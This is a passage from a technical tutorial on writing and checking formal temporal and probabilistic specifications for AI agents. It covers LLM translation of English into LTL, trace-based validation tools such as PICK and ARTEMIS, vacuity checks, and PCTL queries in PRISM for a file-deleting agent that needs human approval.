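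A translator can also decline to answer. Wang and colleagues give each formula a suspicion score with two parts. For the first, one model translates the formula back into English and another rates how well the result matches the original. For the second, the translator repeats the task five times and the software measures how many answers fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. Comparing meanings rather than text is important because a model can write correct answers in different ways. This is partly why GPT 5.2, the most accurate model in the study by Newcomb and Ochoa, was the least likely to repeat the same formula.

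The system accepts a formula if its suspicion score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use n instructions with known answers and count k, the number of wrong formulas that a given threshold would accept. They choose the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.10.

On average, at most 10% of all new instructions should then lead to an accepted wrong formula, if they resemble the calibration instructions. With 600 instructions, k can be at most 59.

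At this setting the system accepted 34.7% of the STL instructions, or about 208 of 600. If 59 of those are wrong, the error rate among accepted formulas is 28%. That is better than the 47% without a filter, but the 10% limit could easily mislead a user, because it is a percentage of all instructions, including those the system declined to translate.

For LTL, the system accepted nothing at the same limit when the researchers calibrated it on all difficulty levels together, because even the least suspicious formulas included too many errors. Calibrating each difficulty level separately did give a usable threshold for the instructions with the most propositions. Agreement between repeated answers is also a weak safeguard, because 37.5% of the translations in the STL tests were wrong even when the repeated answers agreed.

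Another system, ConformalNL2LTL, breaks the translation into a series of questions and passes any with uncertain answers to a stronger model or the user while it is building the formula.

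## How can a writer check that a formula says what was meant?

A formula can be wrong whether it comes from a person, a catalogue or a language model, so the writer should test it before an agent depends on it. The first checks need only the formula. Later ones also need example traces, a second formula or a model of the agent, and they catch mistakes the first ones miss.

### Can the formula be true, and can it be false?

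A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. *LTL Satisfiability Checking* (Rozier and Vardi, 2007) recommends testing this for both the formula and its negation. Every agent fails an unsatisfiable formula and passes one whose negation is unsatisfiable, so either result shows an error.

An ordinary model checker can test whether a formula is satisfiable. In *Symbolic LTL Compilation for Model Checking*, Rozier and Vardi check the negation of the formula against a universal model, which contains every possible trace over the propositions. If the negation fails, the formula is satisfiable, and the counterexample is a trace that satisfies it.

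Two formulas from earlier sections fail this test. No trace satisfies (not r) U (r and G not r), and every trace satisfies the rule that began G((del and not del) → …). But most wrong formulas pass. All four wrong rules for the file agent pass because each is true on some traces and false on others.

The writer should also test whether all the rules joined by "and" are satisfiable, because rules that are satisfiable individually can still contradict each other.

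### Traces with known verdicts

Next, the writer can list some good and bad traces, ideally before looking at the formula, and let a program evaluate the formula on each. For the fresh-approval rule, the list might consist of the four traces that exposed the wrong rules earlier:

- Good: { } { } …
- Good: {ok} {del} { } …
- Bad: {del} {ok} { } …
- Bad: {ok} {del} {del} { } …

Only the last trace exposes the first-approval rule, and a writer who never thinks of a second deletion won't include it.

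The list also has a gap. The formula

((not del) W ok) and G(del → X G(not del))

gives the right verdict on all four traces, but it allows only one deletion in the entire run. Adding {ok} {del} {ok} {del} { } … as a good trace exposes the mistake. Good traces catch formulas that are too strict, and bad traces catch formulas that are too lax. Bad traces deserve extra effort, since participants in the first STL experiment often overlooked the losing runs that a specification allowed.

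Writing such tests by hand is tedious and error-prone. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM generated Test Cases* (2026) evaluates how well language models generate them, though for structural requirements in the specification language Alloy, not temporal ones.

### How many traces are enough?

A list of traces identifies a formula if every other formula that gives the same verdicts on those traces is equivalent to it. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) shows that many formulas have no such finite list.

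A finite list of example traces cannot distinguish F reply, which requires a reply eventually, from every formula that sets a deadline for the reply. Every good trace in the list contains a reply, and every bad trace contains none. If n is the longest wait for a first reply in any good trace, the formula "a reply within n steps" gives the same verdict as F reply on the whole list. Adding a good trace with a longer wait only increases n. Infinite traces don't help, because the first reply in a good trace still comes after finitely many steps.

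Ten Cate and colleagues worked out which sets of operators avoid the problem on finite traces, and few do. Any set that includes "until", or that combines "and", "or" and "not" with any temporal operator, can express formulas that no finite list can uniquely identify.

Their partial remedy is the schematic example, a pattern that stands for many traces at once. In these patterns, a star means any number of repetitions, including none, and "true" stands for any state. On finite traces, two bad patterns cover every way to break the fresh-approval rule:

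1. (not ok)\* (del and not ok) true\*
2. true\* del (not ok)\* (del and not ok) true\*

Pattern 1 describes a deletion before any approval, and pattern 2 describes two deletions with no new approval between them. A formula that rejects every trace matching either pattern is at least as strict as the fresh-approval rule. It can still be too strict, like the formula that allows only one deletion, so the writer also needs traces that the formula should accept.

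ten Cate and colleagues prove that finitely many patterns are enough for any formula built from "and", "or" and "at some later state". They believe that this is not true of LTL as a whole, but have not proved it.

### A second version of the formula

A second person can formalise the same sentence independently, or the same person can use a different method, such as structured English. If the results are A and B, a program can search for a trace that satisfies

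(A and not B) or (not A and B).

This query is the equivalence test that researchers use to grade translations, but here the trace is also useful because it shows a run on which the two versions disagree. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) describe the query in *Automating Requirements Formalization* and run it with the program Spot. The earlier tool LTLTalk also uses it.

Suppose A is the first-approval rule and B is the fresh-approval rule. The search might return {ok} {del} {del} { } …. Without reading either formula, the folder's owner can then decide whether one approval should cover both deletions.

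Comparing two versions of a formula doesn't reveal a mistake that both share. In the 2024 study, 14 participants made the same error when formalising "red is on exactly once", so two of them comparing answers might have found no difference.

A writer can also translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original requirement. Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini (2022) used neural machine translation for this in *Towards Explainable Formal Methods*, and a general language model can now do it too. A faithful translation of del → ok would begin "If the agent deletes a file in the first state", which makes the missing G easy to spot. But (not del) U ok and (not del) W ok could both be translated as "the agent does not delete anything until a human approves". To distinguish them, the translation has to state whether an approval must eventually come.

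### PICK: voting on traces

Using one language model to check another doesn't help if both have the same misconception or if the original request was unclear. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), therefore leave the decision to a person, but ask about concrete examples instead of formulas. Their tool, PICK, works like this:

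1. The user describes the requirement in English, and PICK collects several candidate formulas, about four by default. They can come from different language models, from repeated answers by one model, or from known human mistakes.
2. PICK groups equivalent candidates together and looks for traces that some candidates allow and others forbid.
3. It shows two traces at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each one or answers "unsure".
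4. If the user accepts a trace, every candidate that allows it gets an upvote and every candidate that forbids it gets a downvote. If the user rejects a trace, the candidates that allow it get a downvote and the others get nothing.
5. A candidate with two downvotes is out. PICK stops when one candidate with enough upvotes remains, or when none remain.

Rejecting a trace produces no upvotes because a candidate should not win just by forbidding what the user dislikes. The limit is two downvotes because, when it was one, many people in early trials eliminated every candidate.

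Here is how a session might go for a file owner who wants the fresh-approval rule:

| Trace | Vote | Fresh-approval rule | (not del) W ok | (not del) U ok | G(del → F ok) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } { } … | accept | up | up | down | up |
| {ok} {del} { } … | accept | up | up | up | down |
| {ok} {del} {del} { } … | reject | – | down | down, out | – |
| {del} {ok} { } … | reject | – | – | out | down, out |
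| {ok} {ok} {del} {del} { } … | reject | – | down, out | out | out |

The owner reaches the right formula without needing to know how U differs from W. If the candidates had not included the fresh-approval rule, the same votes would have eliminated all of them. The owner would then know to revise the description, and PICK would apply the old votes to the new candidates.

### Does PICK help?

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK for LTL with 50 crowdworkers, who each solved three problems about coloured lights. The crowdworkers had some programming experience but were not assumed to know LTL, and they saw only traces. People with LTL training had written the wrong candidate formulas in the earlier studies of misconceptions.

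The crowdworkers got 56% of the problems right, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people in those studies. The gain was statistically significant only for "red is on exactly once". People who found the right formula typically needed between 8 and 16 votes, depending on the problem.

This comparison favours the crowdworkers, because the correct formula was always among their candidates, while the trained people had to write their own. It cannot show how much of the gain came from judging traces rather than from having a list to choose from.

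Two other experiments by Prasad and colleagues are more informative on this point, although neither concerns temporal logic. One used regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and the other used access-control policies. In both, a control group chose directly from the list of candidates, while two other groups used versions of PICK. The PICK groups scored higher than the control group on all seven problems. The difference was significant for both PICK groups on three problems and for one of them on two more.

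One of the seven problems, about valid dates, had no correct candidate, so the PICK groups had to eliminate every one. 66% and 70% of them got it right, compared with 26% of the control group. However, PICK users may be too quick to reject candidates. In the access-control study, they were two to four times as likely as the control group to reject every policy, although one was correct. Rejecting every candidate is still safer than accepting a wrong one, because the user knows that something has gone wrong.

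### ARTEMIS: fewer and simpler traces

Traces become hard to judge when a requirement has many propositions, and a long list of candidates can require many votes. ARTEMIS, a system by Mendoza and colleagues, tries to reduce both problems. A language model splits the requirement into parts and translates each part into several options in structured English. For example, "exceeding sensor limits" could become "upon limit" or "whenever limit". The user first confirms that the parts preserve the original meaning, then judges traces for one part at a time, usually with only a few propositions in each.

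ARTEMIS looks for traces that about half of the remaining candidates allow. Each answer removes about half of them, so choosing among n candidates takes roughly log₂ n traces. In one aviation example, three traces were enough to choose among nine candidates, while comparing them in pairs could have taken eight. An even split isn't always possible. If no two candidates allow the same trace, rejecting a trace removes only one of them.

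Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements. It never needed more than 11 traces for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed up to 93. The average difference was smaller, with ARTEMIS needing about 2.5 times fewer traces for requirements with more than ten candidates.

In this test, a program cast the votes instead of a person. It followed an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. In ARTEMIS, a single wrong vote eliminates the right formula. If a person misjudges 5% of traces, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging 11 traces without a mistake is 0.95¹¹, or 57%. The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates. On its own, the language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) failed to produce an acceptable formula for 14% of the requirements, even after 1,000 attempts.

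### Can any agent satisfy the rules?

Rules can be satisfiable together and still be impossible for an agent to follow. Let full mean that the folder is full, and suppose the owner adds a clean-up rule to the fresh-approval rule:

G(full → F del)

Some traces satisfy both rules, such as one where the folder never fills up. But the agent controls only del, so if the folder fills up and the human never approves a deletion, the agent must break one of the rules.

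A specification is realizable if some agent can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Rozier and Vardi describe realizability as a stronger check than satisfiability. To check realizability, the writer has to say which propositions the agent controls and which the environment controls.

When a long specification is unrealizable, the writer needs to know which rules conflict. An unrealizable core is a subset of the rules that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one rule is removed. Here, the clean-up rule and (not del) W ok form a core. Fixing that conflict may leave another, because the clean-up rule also forms a core with the other half of the fresh-approval rule, which lets an agent delete once without approval but not a second time.

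The owner can fix both by assuming that the human keeps approving, but the assumption has to go in the right place. The formula

(GF ok) → (both rules)

is true on any run where the human eventually stops approving, whatever the agent deletes. A safer version applies the assumption only to the clean-up rule:

(fresh-approval rule) and ((GF ok) → G(full → F del))

An agent can satisfy this formula by waiting for approval before it deletes anything. A realizability check would not have revealed the problem with the first version, because an agent can satisfy that version too.

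### Did the agent pass for the wrong reason?

The remaining checks need a model of the agent. Suppose the writer wants every request to get a reply, G(request → F reply), but the model leaves out the step in which requests arrive:

| State | Propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| idle | { } | idle, work |
| work | { } | idle |

The formula request → F reply is vacuously satisfied in this model because request is false in every state. The model checker therefore reports a pass even though the agent never replies to anything.

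A vacuity check replaces part of the formula with something stricter and runs the model checker again. In G(request → F reply), replacing F reply with "false" gives G(request → false), which means the same as G(not request). The model passes this formula too, so F reply had no effect on the result. The tool can also replace request with "true", which gives GF reply. If a model passes that formula, the agent keeps replying whether or not anyone asks.

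Beer and colleagues developed an efficient vacuity check for a limited class of formulas. *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, extends the idea to CTL\*, with a method that checks whether every part of the formula affects the result. The method can also produce an interesting witness, which here would be a run that satisfies the rule and contains a request. The writer can read this run to see how the agent behaves when the rule applies.

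Vacuity detection flags one of the two wrong rules that the file agent passed earlier, del → ok. The agent never deletes anything in its first state, so it satisfies this rule even when "false" replaces ok. Vacuity detection does not flag the other rule, (not del) W ok, because the same replacement gives G(not del), which the agent fails.

Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that a vacuous pass often points to a problem in the model, its environment or the formula. It can also be harmless. For example, a rule about what must happen after a crash passes vacuously if the agent never crashes, which is good news. Users find some vacuity reports highly informative and others meaningless, according to Ben-David and Kupferman, who propose ranking them by importance in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*.

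*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* adapts vacuity checking to a set of formulas without a model. For example, if one rule is G(not del), which forbids deletion, a second rule about what must follow each deletion has no effect. This check helps early in a project, but Rozier and Vardi warn that it misses many possible errors.

### Breaking the model on purpose

Vacuity detection changes the formula and keeps the model. The writer can also do the opposite, by adding a fault to the model and checking whether the formula notices. Take the file agent without its retry, so that each deletion leads back to wait. It satisfies all three rules in this table, which shows what happens after each change:

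| Change to the model | Fresh-approval rule | (not del) W ok | del → ok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step from delete to delete | fails | passes | passes |
| Add a step from wait to delete | fails | fails | passes |
| Send approved to wait instead of delete | passes | passes | passes |

The first change exposes the flaw in the first-approval rule, which the vacuity check missed. After the third change, the agent never deletes anything, but all three rules still pass. As before, the specification also needs a rule that requires the agent to do some work, such as (GF ok) → (F del).

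A formula that still passes after a change to the model isn't always too weak, because some changes are harmless. The writer has to judge whether each change is harmful, and the results are only as reliable as the model.

### The requirement nobody thought of

All of these checks compare the formula with something a person or program has already supplied, such as a trace, another formula or a model. If none of these reflects a requirement, the checks can't reveal that it is missing. PICK, for instance, chooses traces on which its candidates disagree. If every candidate omits the same requirement, they won't disagree about it, and a trace that shows the problem will appear only by luck.

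Sometimes the problem doesn't appear in any trace. The propositions ok and del don't identify a file, so if the agent deletes the wrong one after an approval, the trace is still {ok} {del} { } … Everyone who votes on this trace will accept it, and every version of the formula should allow it. Only an owner who realises that the agent might delete the wrong file will add propositions to tell the files apart.

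## What does a probability bound mean when an agent can choose?

The checks in the last section also apply to probabilistic formulas, but a bound such as "at least 0.9" needs more care. When an agent can choose between actions, its probability of finishing its task depends on how it chooses, so the writer has to know which of the possible probabilities the formula limits.

### PCTL on a Markov chain

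A bound is simple to interpret in a Markov chain because the chain contains no choices. PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false of a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a run. A state formula is an atomic proposition, a combination of state formulas using "not", "and", "or" and →, or a bound such as P≥p[ψ], P>p[ψ], P≤p[ψ] or P<p[ψ]. Here ψ is a path formula, which consists of one temporal operator applied to state formulas. X and U mean the same as in LTL, and φ U≤k χ also requires χ to hold within k steps.

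F φ is short for "true U φ". PCTL does not allow "not" in front of a path formula, so G φ cannot be defined as "not F not φ". Instead, P≥p[G φ] means P≤1−p[F not φ], because a run either keeps φ true forever or reaches a state where φ is false.

P≥p[ψ] holds in a state if the runs that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p. The probability that a run begins in a particular way is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the file agent receives an approval with probability 0.1 at each waiting step, always deletes after an approval, and retries after a deletion with probability 0.02. The beginning

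wait, approved, delete, delete

broke the fresh-approval rule earlier. It has probability 0.1 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.002.

The agent runs forever and keeps returning to the delete state, with a 2% chance of a retry each time. After 100 approved deletions, the chance that none of them led to a retry is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Over an infinite run it is zero, and it would still be zero if only one deletion in a million led to a retry. A probability bound on something that must never happen in an endless run therefore often needs a time limit.

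State formulas can contain bounds, and path formulas can contain state formulas, so bounds can be nested. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give the example

not oper → P≥1[F P>0.99[G≤100 oper]].

If the system is down, then with probability 1 it reaches a state from which it has a better than 99% chance of staying up for 100 steps.

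Text generation by a language model is a Markov chain if software draws each next token at random. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds such a chain, with a state for each possible text so far. To keep the chain small, the tool follows only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability, and sends the rest to a dead end. The model checker Storm can then compute, for example, the probability that the text becomes biased. A result of zero covers only the tokens that the tool kept. If it keeps 90% of the probability at each of five steps, 41% of the total probability goes to the dead end.

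### Every scheduler must meet the bound

The schedulers of an MDP can base their choices on the whole history of the run, and they can choose at random. A bound has to hold under all of them, so it is enough to check the scheduler that makes ψ least likely for a lower bound, or most likely for an upper bound. PRISM's *The P operator* describes the queries Pmin=?[ψ] and Pmax=?[ψ], which return the lowest and highest probability of ψ over all schedulers. So P≥p[ψ] holds if Pmin is at least p, and P≤p[ψ] holds if Pmax is at most p.

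Sometimes the writer wants to know whether some scheduler meets a bound. PCTL can express this with a negation. If it is false that every scheduler keeps the probability below p, then some scheduler reaches p or more:

| Meaning | Formula | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every scheduler gives at least p | P≥p[ψ] | Pmin ≥ p |
| Every scheduler gives less than p | P<p[ψ] | Pmax < p |
| Some scheduler gives at least p | not P<p[ψ] | Pmax ≥ p |
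| Some scheduler gives less than p | not P≥p[ψ] | Pmin < p |

The double negative is easy to get wrong. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (2013) avoids it by writing ∀P for "every scheduler" and ∃P for "some scheduler".

### Ask, act or wait

Here is a small MDP for an agent with one task. Forejt and colleagues use a similar model, with a safe procedure that often has to restart and a risky one that can fail completely.

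| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | ask | done with probability 0.5, otherwise start |
| start | act | done with probability 0.9, harm with probability 0.1 |
| start | wait | start |

The states done and harm are final, so a run that reaches one of them stays there.

"Act" always ends the task, so a run can contain it at most once. The probability of harm is 0.1 times the probability that the agent ever chooses "act", so its maximum is 0.1. An agent that always asks fails to finish in its first n steps with probability 0.5ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the agent finishes with probability 1, whereas an agent that always waits never finishes.

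| Query | Value | A scheduler that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Pmax=?[F harm] | 0.1 | act at once |
| Pmin=?[F harm] | 0 | always ask |
| Pmax=?[F done] | 1 | always ask |
| Pmin=?[F done] | 0 | always wait |

P≤0.1[F harm] is true in the state "start", so no agent in this model can cause harm with a probability above 0.1. P<0.1[F harm] is false, because an agent that chooses "act" immediately causes harm with a probability of exactly 0.1. Removing "act" from the available actions, as a shield might do, would reduce the maximum probability of harm to zero.

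The result for F done is stranger. P≥0.9[F done] is false because the agent might wait forever, and P<0.9[F done] is false because it might keep asking. Under any one scheduler, the probability is either at least 0.9 or below it. But the formula

P≥0.9[F done] or P<0.9[F done]

is false in start. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, explain this with a similar formula: each P covers all schedulers separately, so "or" can hold only if one of the two bounds holds under every scheduler by itself. Their logic, HyperPCTL, lets the writer name a scheduler first and then compare probabilities under it. The extra power has a price, since no algorithm can check every HyperPCTL formula on every MDP. One can if the schedulers have no memory and toss no coins.

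A bound's failure doesn't imply that the opposite bound holds. Computing Pmin and Pmax is more informative than checking only whether a bound holds. PRISM can also produce a scheduler that attains the computed value, which serves the same purpose as a counterexample. Here it would show that P≥0.9[F done] fails because of endless waiting, not because of the risk in "act".

### A deadline changes the best choice

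A scheduler is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state. For F done and F harm, memoryless schedulers that don't choose randomly can achieve both the minimum and maximum probabilities. Forejt and colleagues note that this holds for reaching any set of states in a finite MDP.

It stops being true with a deadline. Suppose the task has to be done within two steps. With one step left, the options are worth 0.5 for "ask", 0.9 for "act" and 0 for "wait", so the best is to act. With two steps left, they are worth:

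- ask: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95
- act: 0.9
- wait: 0.9, by acting in the second step

Pmax=?[F≤2 done] is 0.95, which the agent reaches by asking first and then acting if the request fails. It is in the state start both times but has to choose differently, so it must remember which step it is in. An agent without memory gets 0.75 by always asking and 0.9 by always acting. Choosing randomly at each step raises this only to about 0.903, with "ask" chosen one time in eight. If the modeller adds a step counter to the state, a memoryless scheduler is enough, but the model grows with the deadline.

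The deadline also affects safety. Without one, the best way to finish is to keep asking, which never causes harm. With a deadline of k steps, the best plan is to ask up to k − 1 times and then act if the task is still unfinished. A longer deadline makes this risky last step less likely, because more runs finish before it, but the best plan always includes it. Adding "within k steps" to a goal therefore gives an agent that maximises the goal a reason to take the risk, so the specification also needs a bound on harm.

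Memory can also matter when a probability has to equal a particular value. In this model, an agent that asks once and then waits forever finishes with probability exactly 0.5. An agent without memory finishes either with probability 0 or with probability 0.9 or more, even if it chooses actions at random. Ábrahám and colleagues give an example where an agent needs both memory and randomness. One action leads to the goal with certainty and the other leaves the agent where it is, so the agent can reach the goal with probability 0.5 only by tossing a coin once and remembering the result.

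### Where to put P

Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs contain an incident and that the agent never responds to one. A first attempt at requiring a response puts the whole rule inside the bound:

P≥0.9[G(incident → F response)]

The formula is true. In 95% of runs there is no incident, so the rule holds vacuously, and 0.95 is more than the required 0.9. A second attempt puts the bound inside the implication:

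P≥1[G(incident → P≥0.9[F response])]

This formula is false because 5% of runs reach the state where the incident occurs, and the inner bound fails there because the probability of a response is 0. The outer bound has to be 1. If the writer relaxes it to 0.9, the formula becomes true for the same reason the first attempt was.

The first formula belongs to PCTL\* rather than strict PCTL, because its P contains two temporal operators. PCTL\* is a larger logic that allows any LTL formula inside P. PRISM accepts both, so it won't warn a writer who has chosen the wrong one.

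The inner bound is not always the stricter of the two. Take the file agent as a Markov chain again. It satisfies

P≥1[G(del → P≥0.95[X(not del)])]

because each deletion leads to a retry with a probability of only 0.02. Yet its probability of keeping the fresh-approval rule for a whole infinite run is 0, so P≥0.95 around that rule is false. An inner bound limits the risk per event, and an outer bound limits the risk per run. An agent that handles many events can be reliable each time and still be almost certain to fail once.

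A third reading concerns only the runs that contain an incident: how many of them get a response? On a Markov chain, PRISM can answer this by dividing one probability by another:

P=?[F(incident and F response)] / P=?[F incident]

The answer here is 0 / 0.05 = 0. On an MDP, the writer can't simply divide one Pmax by another, because the two values may come from different schedulers.

Mavridou and colleagues had to decide what a probability bound should cover when they added probabilities to FRET's structured English. They considered putting the probability field directly before the response, but there it would apply to a condition on one state, whose probability is always 0 or 1. Putting it at the beginning would apply the bound to the whole requirement. FRET could then not express "if A, then with probability at least 0.9 eventually B", and requirements with rare conditions could again pass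 vacuously. They put the field just before the timing, so the bound covers only the timing and the response. If the requirement has no scope or condition, the bound covers all of it. This choice seems to exclude few requirements, since only eight of the 391 they collected nest bounds in a way that FRET doesn't support.

A writer can also lose the outer part altogether:

incident → P≥0.9[F response]

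This formula is also missing a G. According to PRISM's *Property Specification*, the tool reports the result for the initial state by default, so the formula passes if no incident is under way at the start. Older versions of PRISM checked every state, so a formula from an old example may be weaker now than when it was written. Adding P≥1[G(…)] fixes this, as does writing filter(forall, …), which makes PRISM check every reachable state.

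### Who makes the choices?

PRISM recommends an MDP both for decisions that someone wants to optimise and for an unknown scheduler or environment. The model looks the same in both cases, but we must ask different questions about it.

If "ask", "act" and "wait" are options for an agent that nobody has built yet, the designer wants to know whether a good agent exists, and the relevant value is Pmax(F done), which is 1. If the agent exists but nobody knows how it chooses, the reviewer needs a result that covers every scheduler, and the relevant value is Pmin(F done), which is 0. If the agent's policy is known, the modeller can insert it into the MDP, which then becomes a Markov chain with a single probability of finishing. For an agent that always acts, that probability is 0.9.

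Trouble starts when one MDP contains choices by both the agent and its environment. Suppose that after each question, the human decides whether to answer. An answer leads to done with probability 0.5 and back to start otherwise, while ignoring the question always leads back to start. Three numbers now describe the chance of finishing:

| Agent | Human | Probability of F done |
|---|---|---|
| tries to finish | helps | 1 |
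| tries to finish | obstructs | 0.9 |
| avoids finishing | obstructs | 0 |

Pmax gives the first number, because it lets one scheduler make all the choices in favour of finishing, including the human's. Pmin gives the last, which assumes that the agent tries to fail its own task. The agent can guarantee a probability of 0.9 whatever the human does, because a human who ignores every question can make asking useless but has no influence on "act". Neither Pmax nor Pmin gives this number. Computing it requires a stochastic game, an MDP that records which player chooses in each state.

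Uncertain probabilities raise a similar issue. If the modeller knows only that "act" succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, PRISM can treat the exact value as a second kind of choice. The query Pmaxmin=?[F≤2 done] finds the best scheduler against the worst probabilities in the range. Asking and then acting gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.925. Pmaxmax uses the best probabilities instead and gives 0.975.

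### Ruling out endless waiting

P≥0.9[F done] fails in the original model only because an agent could wait forever. If the writer considers that unrealistic, a fairness assumption can exclude such waiting. Forejt and colleagues define PCTL relative to a class of schedulers, which normally includes all schedulers but can be limited to fair ones.

Here, a scheduler is fair if, with probability 1, it never reaches a point after which it only waits. Under a fair scheduler, a run that stays in start forever would have to contain infinitely many questions, each with a 0.5 chance of finishing, and such runs have probability 0. Every fair scheduler therefore reaches done or harm with probability 1. Since harm has probability at most 0.1, done has probability at least 0.9. Restricting the schedulers to fair ones raises the minimum probability of done from 0 to 0.9, so the bound that failed is now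 true.

Assuming that the agent won't wait forever has reversed the verdict, so that assumption needs a justification. It is easy to justify for an operating system that gives every program a turn, but for a learned agent it is a claim about behaviour that someone would have to check.

### One scheduler or several?

Forejt and colleagues warn that nested formulas can be subtle, because each P has its own quantification over schedulers. Consider an agent that should always be able to finish. The formula

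not P<1[F done]

is true wherever some scheduler finishes with probability 1, which means in start and done but not in harm. Call it can-finish. The requirement that some scheduler always preserves this ability is then

not P<1[G can-finish].

An agent that waits forever satisfies the formula, because the outer P is evaluated under the scheduler that always waits and the inner P under the one that always asks. Like AG EF reset in CTL, the formula describes a possibility that the agent may never use.

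A designer who also wants the agent to finish needs one scheduler for the whole formula. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) uses this meaning for synthesis, where a program searches for a policy that satisfies the formula. Under this reading, the agent that always asks satisfies P≥1[G P≥1[F done]], but the agent that waits forever does not, because its own probability of finishing is 0.

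Synthesis is much harder than model checking. Even for formulas without nesting, a suitable policy may need both memory and random choices. If the search is limited to policies with neither, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If policies may use both, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide if a suitable one exists. Ohlmann and colleagues call this problem undecidable in their introduction but list it as open in their table, and the proofs they cite concern slightly richer logics.

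They offer an algorithm for a restricted part of PCTL, which allows nested bounds but excludes "or", "next" and most uses of "until". The algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy if one exists that meets every bound with room to spare. The guarantee doesn't cover specifications that can be met only exactly, such as one with a bound of 1.

### Expected costs

Some requirements limit an average instead of a probability. For these, the R operator bounds the expected total of a model's rewards, which is PRISM's term even for costs. For example, R≤5[F done] requires the expected total accumulated before the run reaches done to be at most 5. As with P, the bound must hold under every scheduler. Rmin=? and Rmax=? return the minimum and maximum expected totals over all schedulers.

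Suppose each action in start has a reward of 1, so that the total reward counts steps. An agent that always asks needs two steps on average to reach done. An agent that acts at once takes only one step, but it misses done with probability 0.1. PRISM defines the expected reward for reaching a target as infinite if the probability of reaching it is below 1, so this agent's expected reward is infinite. Rmin=?[F done] is therefore 2, and the scheduler that attains it always asks.

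The result depends on the target. If the writer asks for the minimum expected time until the task is over, Rmin=?[F(done or harm)], the answer is 1, which the agent attains by acting at once. Both queries seem to mean "finish quickly", but the second counts harm as finishing.

An average also doesn't show how much runs vary. The agent that always asks takes two steps on average, but one run in eight is still unfinished after three. If slow runs matter, a bound such as P≥0.9[F≤4 done] states the requirement more directly. This agent meets it, with a probability of about 0.94.

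### Several objectives at once

Suppose the designer wants the agent to finish within two steps and avoid harm. One scheduler finishes in time with probability 0.95, and another never causes harm. A PCTL formula that joins these two claims with "and" is true of the model, even though no single scheduler does both. The best scheduler that never causes harm asks twice, and it finishes in time with probability 0.75.

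PRISM has a separate kind of query for this, which applies several bounds to one scheduler:

multi(P≥0.95[F≤2 done], P≤0[F≤2 harm])

P changes its meaning inside "multi". On its own, P≤0.02[F harm] must hold under every scheduler, and it is false because the agent could act. Inside "multi", the default question is whether some scheduler meets all the bounds. The query multi(P≥0.9[F done], P≤0.02[F harm]) is therefore true, because the agent that always asks meets both bounds. This result does not guarantee that every agent meets them.

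The designer can also fix one objective and optimise the other:

multi(Pmax=?[F≤2 done], P≤0.02[F≤2 harm])

The best plan is to ask first. If that fails, the agent tosses a weighted coin, acting with probability 0.4 and asking again with probability 0.6. Harm then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the agent finishes in time with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.83.

Without the coin, the best plan within the limit reaches only 0.75. The agent also needs memory, because it treats the second step differently from the first.

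If the designer hasn't decided how much harm is tolerable, PRISM can compute the Pareto curve, the set of combinations in which neither objective can improve without making the other worse. In this model the curve is a straight line from a 0.75 probability of timely completion with no harm to a 0.95 probability with a 0.05 probability of harm, so each extra percentage point of harm adds four points of timely completion. Acting at once lies below the line, with more harm and a lower chance of finishing on time than asking first and then acting. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) showed that a program can approximate such a curve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. The designer still has to decide how much harm to accept when choosing a point on the curve.

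## How is an agent turned into a Markov model?

The last section assumed that the models already existed. Someone has to build them, either by hand or from records of the agent's behaviour, and a checker's results are only as reliable as the model it checks.

### Writing the model by hand

A PRISM model consists of modules, which can stand for the agent, a user or anything else that changes. According to PRISM's *Modules And Variables*, a module's variables describe the states it can be in, and its commands describe how it moves between them. PRISM's *Commands* gives this example:

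`[] x=0 -> 0.8:(x'=0) + 0.2:(x'=1);`

If x is 0, it stays 0 with probability 0.8 and becomes 1 with probability 0.2. The condition before the arrow is the guard, and x' means the next value of x.

In this version of the file agent, a human approves deletions. After a deletion fails, the agent can now choose to retry or to wait for a new approval.

```
mdp

const double p = 0.1;    // chance of an approval in one waiting step
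const double e = 0.02;   // chance that a deletion fails

module human
  ok : bool init false;  // true only when an approval arrives
  [wait]   true -> p:(ok'=true) + (1-p):(ok'=false);
  [delete] true -> (ok'=false);
  [retry]  true -> (ok'=false);
endmodule

module agent
  del : bool init false; // true only when a deletion happens
  err : bool init false; // true if that deletion failed
  [wait]   !ok -> (del'=false) & (err'=false);
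  [delete] ok  -> e:(del'=true)&(err'=true)
                + (1-e):(del'=true)&(err'=false);
  [retry]  err -> e:(del'=true)&(err'=true)
                + (1-e):(del'=true)&(err'=false);
endmodule

label "ok"  = ok;
label "del" = del;
```

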